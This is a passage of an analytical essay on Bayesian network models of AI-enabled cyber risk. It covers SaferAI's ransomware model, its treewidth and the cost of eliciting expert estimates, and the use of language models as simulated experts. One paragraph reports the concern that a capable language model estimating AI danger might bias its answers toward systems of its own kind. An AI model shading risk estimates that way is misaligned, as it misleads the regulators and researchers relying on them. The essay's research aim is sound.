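10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

The modellers add AI through two variables without parents, one for the Cybench benchmark and one for BountyBench. Cybench consists of security puzzles, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies have paid rewards. Each variable's state is the hardest task that an AI system can complete out of five selected from that benchmark. The experts estimate each risk factor at each level of the relevant benchmark. For instance, they estimate how often attackers would gain initial access with an AI system that can solve the third-hardest BountyBench task.

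A program fits a distribution to each expert's best guess and range, using a beta distribution for probabilities and a PERT distribution for quantities such as the number of attackers. It then runs a forward Monte Carlo simulation. For each sample, it picks one expert at random and draws all the factors from that expert's distributions.

### The width of the ransomware model

If the attack steps are read as a chain, each step has two parents: the previous step and one of the two benchmark scores. A junction tree can therefore use one group for each pair of neighbouring steps, with both benchmark scores added to every group:

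{previous step, this step, BountyBench, Cybench}.

Every family fits inside one of these groups. Each step appears in two adjacent groups and the benchmark scores appear in all of them, so the tree is valid. Each group has four variables, so the width is at most 3, however many steps the attack has. If the benchmarks alternate along a long chain, the width is exactly 3.

The ransomware model has an even smaller width, 2, because its steps do not alternate between the two benchmarks. According to the mapping in the paper's appendix, BountyBench informs initial access, execution of malicious code and privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights). Cybench informs lateral movement, impact (encrypting the victim's data) and extortion, which all come later in the list of steps. The four other steps that can fail have no benchmark, so no group has to contain both scores. In the published version,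 the modellers set both scores to known values, which leaves a chain of width 1.

For some tactics in other scenarios, any one of several techniques is enough, so an OR gate combines them. The gate raises the upper bound on the width from 3 to 4 if the modeller builds it up two inputs at a time.

Each step has two states and each benchmark has six (the five tasks and a baseline without useful AI), so the table for a group with two steps and both benchmark scores has only 2 × 2 × 6 × 6 = 144 entries. Solving ten such groups exactly for each of the 100,000 samples that Murray and colleagues drew would take about 0.14 seconds.

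Multiplying the four factors to get the annual damage does not require a large table either. If the program draws an expert's factors independently and the benchmark scores are fixed, the mean damage for that expert is the product of the factors' means. Averaging these products over the experts gives the overall mean without sampling.

The sampling is meant to show the spread. For AI systems at the October 2025 level, the ransomware model with simulated experts' estimates gives a 90% range for annual damage of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a factor of about 200. An exact algorithm would give the same range, because the uncertainty comes from the inputs.

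### What the ransomware network cannot answer

A low width means a computer could answer any query quickly, but SaferAI's network does not contain enough information to answer most queries. Murray and colleagues call the network "somewhat underparameterized" and say, for example, that it lacks the information to compute the probability of success in one tactic given success in another.

The models' conditional probability tables are incomplete because experts are asked only how likely each step is to succeed if the previous step succeeded. The missing rows, which would give the probability of success after a failed step, do not affect the probability that the whole attack succeeds, because an attack with a failed step has already failed. But an investigator who finds stolen data on a server would need them to work out how the attackers got in.

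Even the main query depends on how experts interpret the question. Multiplying their answers is correct if success at the previous step implies that all the earlier steps succeeded. But in the paper, the steps can be in a different order from the attack, and one step can stand for several uses of the same tactic, so an expert might condition on the previous step alone.

The difference can be large. Suppose half of the targets have weak defences. Each of ten steps succeeds with probability 0.9 against a weak target and 0.1 against a strong one, independently of the other steps. The whole attack succeeds with probability

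(0.9¹⁰ + 0.1¹⁰) / 2 = 17.4%.

Success at one step makes it more likely that the target is weak, so the probability of success at the next step rises from 0.5 to 0.82. If experts condition only on the previous step, the product is

0.5 × 0.82⁹ = 8.4%,

which is less than half the correct figure. Conditioning on benchmark scores accounts for dependence caused by the AI's capability, but not for dependence caused by the target's defences.

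A modeller could correct this by adding a variable for the quality of the defences. That would take hardly any more computation, but it would double the number of questions for experts.

### The experts' workload

The ransomware model has ten factors that depend on a benchmark, and each benchmark has five levels, so each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. Each estimate took four numbers under the IDEA protocol, so over two rounds the nine experts supplied

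9 × 2 × 50 × 4 = 3,600 numbers,

along with their reasons. Murray and colleagues had approached 43 specialists to find these nine, and they describe the process as taking weeks or months. To save questions, they did not ask about any step with a baseline probability of success of 85% or more. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models.

The table shows what would happen if the modellers made the ransomware model more realistic, assuming each change applies to all ten factors.

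| Change to the ransomware model | Width at most | Entries in largest table | Estimates per expert per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 24 | 50 |
| Add weak or strong defences as a common cause | 3 | 48 | 101 |
| Make every factor depend on both benchmarks | 3 | 144 | 250 |
| Make every factor depend on three benchmarks | 4 | 864 | 1,250 |
| Make every factor depend on four benchmarks | 5 | 5,184 | 6,250 |

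In the last row, the largest table would still take up only 41 kilobytes on a computer, but each expert would have to answer more than 6,000 questions. Murray and colleagues used two of the 24 cyber benchmarks they considered. They say this growth in the number of estimates is the obstacle to using several benchmarks for one factor, and suggest adding hidden common factors instead.

The same pressure explains other simplifications. The models leave out partial successes, alternative routes through an attack and detailed responses by defenders. Lateral movement may happen several times in one attack, but the expert has to give a single probability covering every instance. According to the paper, this makes each question harder, which may lower the quality of the answers. Splitting the step into several would lengthen the chain without raising its treewidth.

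### Small networks and simulated diagrams

The Berkeley white paper on cyber thresholds by Jackson and colleagues (January 2026) argues for Bayesian networks in general and sketches one for phishing. The network's outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Its variables include the AI's command of language, the credibility of the bait, the type of attacker and the share of messages that defences detect.

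The white paper leaves open whether modellers should build one extensive network or a separate one for each type of risk threshold. It predicts that near-term research will produce small to medium-sized networks that answer narrow questions. In networks that small, the arrangement of the arrows hardly affects whether exact inference is feasible. Ten variables with four states each have about a million joint states, and a table of their probabilities takes up 8 MB. Fifteen have about a billion, and the table takes up 8.6 GB. A workstation can therefore solve any network of up to fifteen such variables exactly, even if every variable is joined to every other.

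Continuous variables reduce this margin. Jackson and colleagues suggest that hybrid networks, which mix discrete and continuous variables, may suit risk thresholds best. If a program divides each continuous variable into 20 intervals, seven such variables have 1.28 billion joint states. Beyond that size, the modeller has to calculate the width from the arrows.

The white paper predicts that finding the probabilities will take more work than anything else. The available evidence rarely matches the rows of a probability table. For example, the paper cites an experiment in which a fully automated AI system persuaded 54% of recipients to click on a link. Human experts did equally well, while ordinary phishing messages persuaded 12%. The experiment measured how often people click on persuasive messages that reach them, but not how often staff with recent security training would click, or how many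 of the messages a company's filter would have stopped. The white paper concludes that no standard method yet exists for turning such results into probabilities.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which began before these cyber models, mapped the main disagreements about the dangers of advanced AI as linked diagrams. Its members built the diagrams in Analytica, a commercial program that uses Monte Carlo simulation to propagate uncertainty through a diagram. Treewidth does not affect the running time of such a simulation.

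Valentin Meyer's AMTAIR project (2025) aimed to automate building such models. It uses language models to extract claims and arrows, then probabilities, from a written argument. An argument written for human readers tends to give a small network. Carlsmith's case for existential risk, for example, has six main premises, each conditional on the earlier ones. Treated as a clique, they have a treewidth of 5 and a joint table of 64 entries. A network that combined the arguments of a hundred papers could have a much higher treewidth, and producing it would not require elicitation from people.

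### The 2026 workshop

The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, which compares SaferAI's approach with the Berkeley one, lists the computation needed for inference and the number of parameters as limits on the growth of Bayesian networks. It adds that well-calibrated expert estimates are hard to get. It reports no case in which inference was too slow or ran out of memory, and its open questions are almost all about evidence, structure, validation and governance.

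Participants doubted that current data justify more detailed models. Evidence on AI risk is sparse and often biased, so a detailed model can seem more accurate than it is while its results depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. A coarse model may give more stable results. Even with unlimited time for elicitation, experts might be unable to give reliable estimates for many rows of a large probability table.

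Other findings are reasons to build larger models. Participants noted that a set of scenarios covers only part of the possible harm, so its total may be a lower bound on the risk. A regulator who wants assurance that a system is safe needs an upper bound, which requires wider coverage. The paper also points out that attackers and defenders adapt to each other, which a model could represent with time slices.

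Agreement was emerging that the field should keep several models instead of building a single one. A model for deciding whether a system has crossed a threshold may need a different structure from one for comparing safeguards. Modellers can also compare or average the results of models built on different assumptions. If two models give different estimates of the annual damage but rank three safeguards in the same order, a policymaker can still use the ranking. Each model also keeps its own treewidth if the models are not merged, as with the separate networks of disagreeing experts.

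### Language models as experts

The strongest reason to expect a change is that language models can answer elicitation questions at almost no cost. SaferAI used five simulated experts for all nine of its scenarios. Each was Claude Sonnet 4.5 given a description of a different professional background. One human specialist then checked their estimates of AI's effect for implausible values.

Murray and colleagues compared simulated and human experts on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the humans' by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the humans'. These differences multiply, and the largest difference between the two groups' estimates of how much AI increases total risk was more than a factor of ten.

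The simulated experts also made errors. They sometimes estimated a smaller effect for an AI system that could solve a harder task, although that system could by definition solve all the easier ones too. In two scenarios, their estimates implied that AI available in October 2025 would reduce the total risk. The paper attributes this partly to the experts expecting friction from unreliable tools, and partly to their replacing wide, skewed baseline ranges with narrow, symmetric ones, which lowered the mean without any argument that the risk was lower.

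Some of the human experts' estimates were also flawed. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline it was supposed to build on, and another gave the same answer for every level of a benchmark. Agreement with this panel is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is accurate, whether it comes from a person or from software. Models released since that comparison may do better.

A deeper objection in the workshop paper is that a language model estimating the danger of AI systems is judging systems of its own kind, and a sufficiently capable one might recognise this and bias its answers. Jackson and colleagues do not reject the method, but they call for rigorous validation and human oversight. If modellers accept these conditions, human checking limits the number of reliable table rows, which grows more slowly than the number generated.

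### Could treewidth become the limit?

When estimates are easy to get, modelers can raise treewidth by adding many small tables that connect in a complicated way. Larger tables are less of a danger because they are impractical to fill in. A variable with 30 two-state parents would push the treewidth to at least 30, but its table would have about a billion rows, too many even for a language model to fill in one at a time.

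Limiting the number of judgements experts must make does not by itself keep a model's treewidth small. A 30-by-30 grid of two-state variables, for example, has a treewidth of 30 but needs only 3,481 probabilities, slightly fewer than the 3,600 numbers that SaferAI's nine experts supplied for ten factors. Five simulated experts would have to make about 17,400 estimates for the grid, which is feasible.

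Models with time steps can reach the limit of exact inference with even fewer expert judgements, because they can use the same tables every year unless the probabilities change from year to year. Suppose 30 two-state variables each depend on two variables from the previous year. Their tables have 120 rows in total, apart from the starting probabilities. An expert could fill in those rows in a day, but if all 30 variables become dependent, the table passed between years has more than a billion entries.

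Linking SaferAI's models would be much less of a problem. Murray and colleagues suggest connecting the scenario in which criminals steal and sell passwords to the ransomware scenario, in which other criminals use them. This would make one longer chain. Placing all nine scenarios under the same two benchmark scores would also leave the width at 3, or 4 with OR gates, because the scenarios would share only those scores.

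Shared causes that affect scattered steps in several scenarios would add more. These might include police activity, the price of stolen data or the spread of a particular defence. In the worst case, every group would have to contain all of them. With 24 two-state causes, the largest table would have

144 × 2²⁴ = 2.4 billion entries

and take up 19 GB. Each step might still have only three or four parents, so experts could fill in all the tables.

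Entering incident reports as evidence could make treewidth a limit sooner, because observing an effect links its possible causes. The white paper recommends diagnostic reasoning, which uses this kind of evidence. In SaferAI's models, past incidents instead set baseline rates, such as the number of attacks per year. The only evidence entered is the benchmark scores, which have no parents, so observing them lowers the width.

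The statements SaferAI wants to make also tend to need only easy queries. Murray and colleagues give the example of being 90% confident that annual damage will exceed $1 billion if a system scores above a certain level on a benchmark. Forward simulation can estimate that probability in a network of any treewidth. A large treewidth is a serious problem only when the query includes unlikely evidence about effects, because forward simulation then discards most of its samples.

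### Observations that would settle it

The published models suggest that elicitation is a tighter limit today than memory. The ransomware model's experts had almost run out of patience at 50 estimates per round, while a laptop could easily handle tables two hundred times larger than the model's. The small networks that the white paper recommends would also fit easily in memory.

If expert judgement remains the limit, new networks will probably stay at a few dozen variables or have simple shapes such as chains. A faster computer would not change their answers. Most of the spread in the results would come from disagreement between experts, and exact and approximate programs would give almost the same figure from the same probability tables. Funding for more experts, controlled experiments and better incident data would improve the models more than new algorithms would.

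If treewidth is becoming the limit, we should start to see published networks that have complete probability tables but that exact software cannot solve. The min-fill heuristic would find only elimination orders of width 30 or more, and lower bounds close to those widths would show that no much better order exists. Queries about the future would still be easy, but queries that include several incident reports would give different answers under different approximation methods. These signs should appear first in models that use language-model estimates, yearly time steps and evidence from incidents.

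Modellers could make the comparison easy by reporting three numbers with every network: the width a heuristic finds, a lower bound on the treewidth, and the number of probabilities someone had to judge. SaferAI's paper reports the elicitation effort in detail but gives no width.
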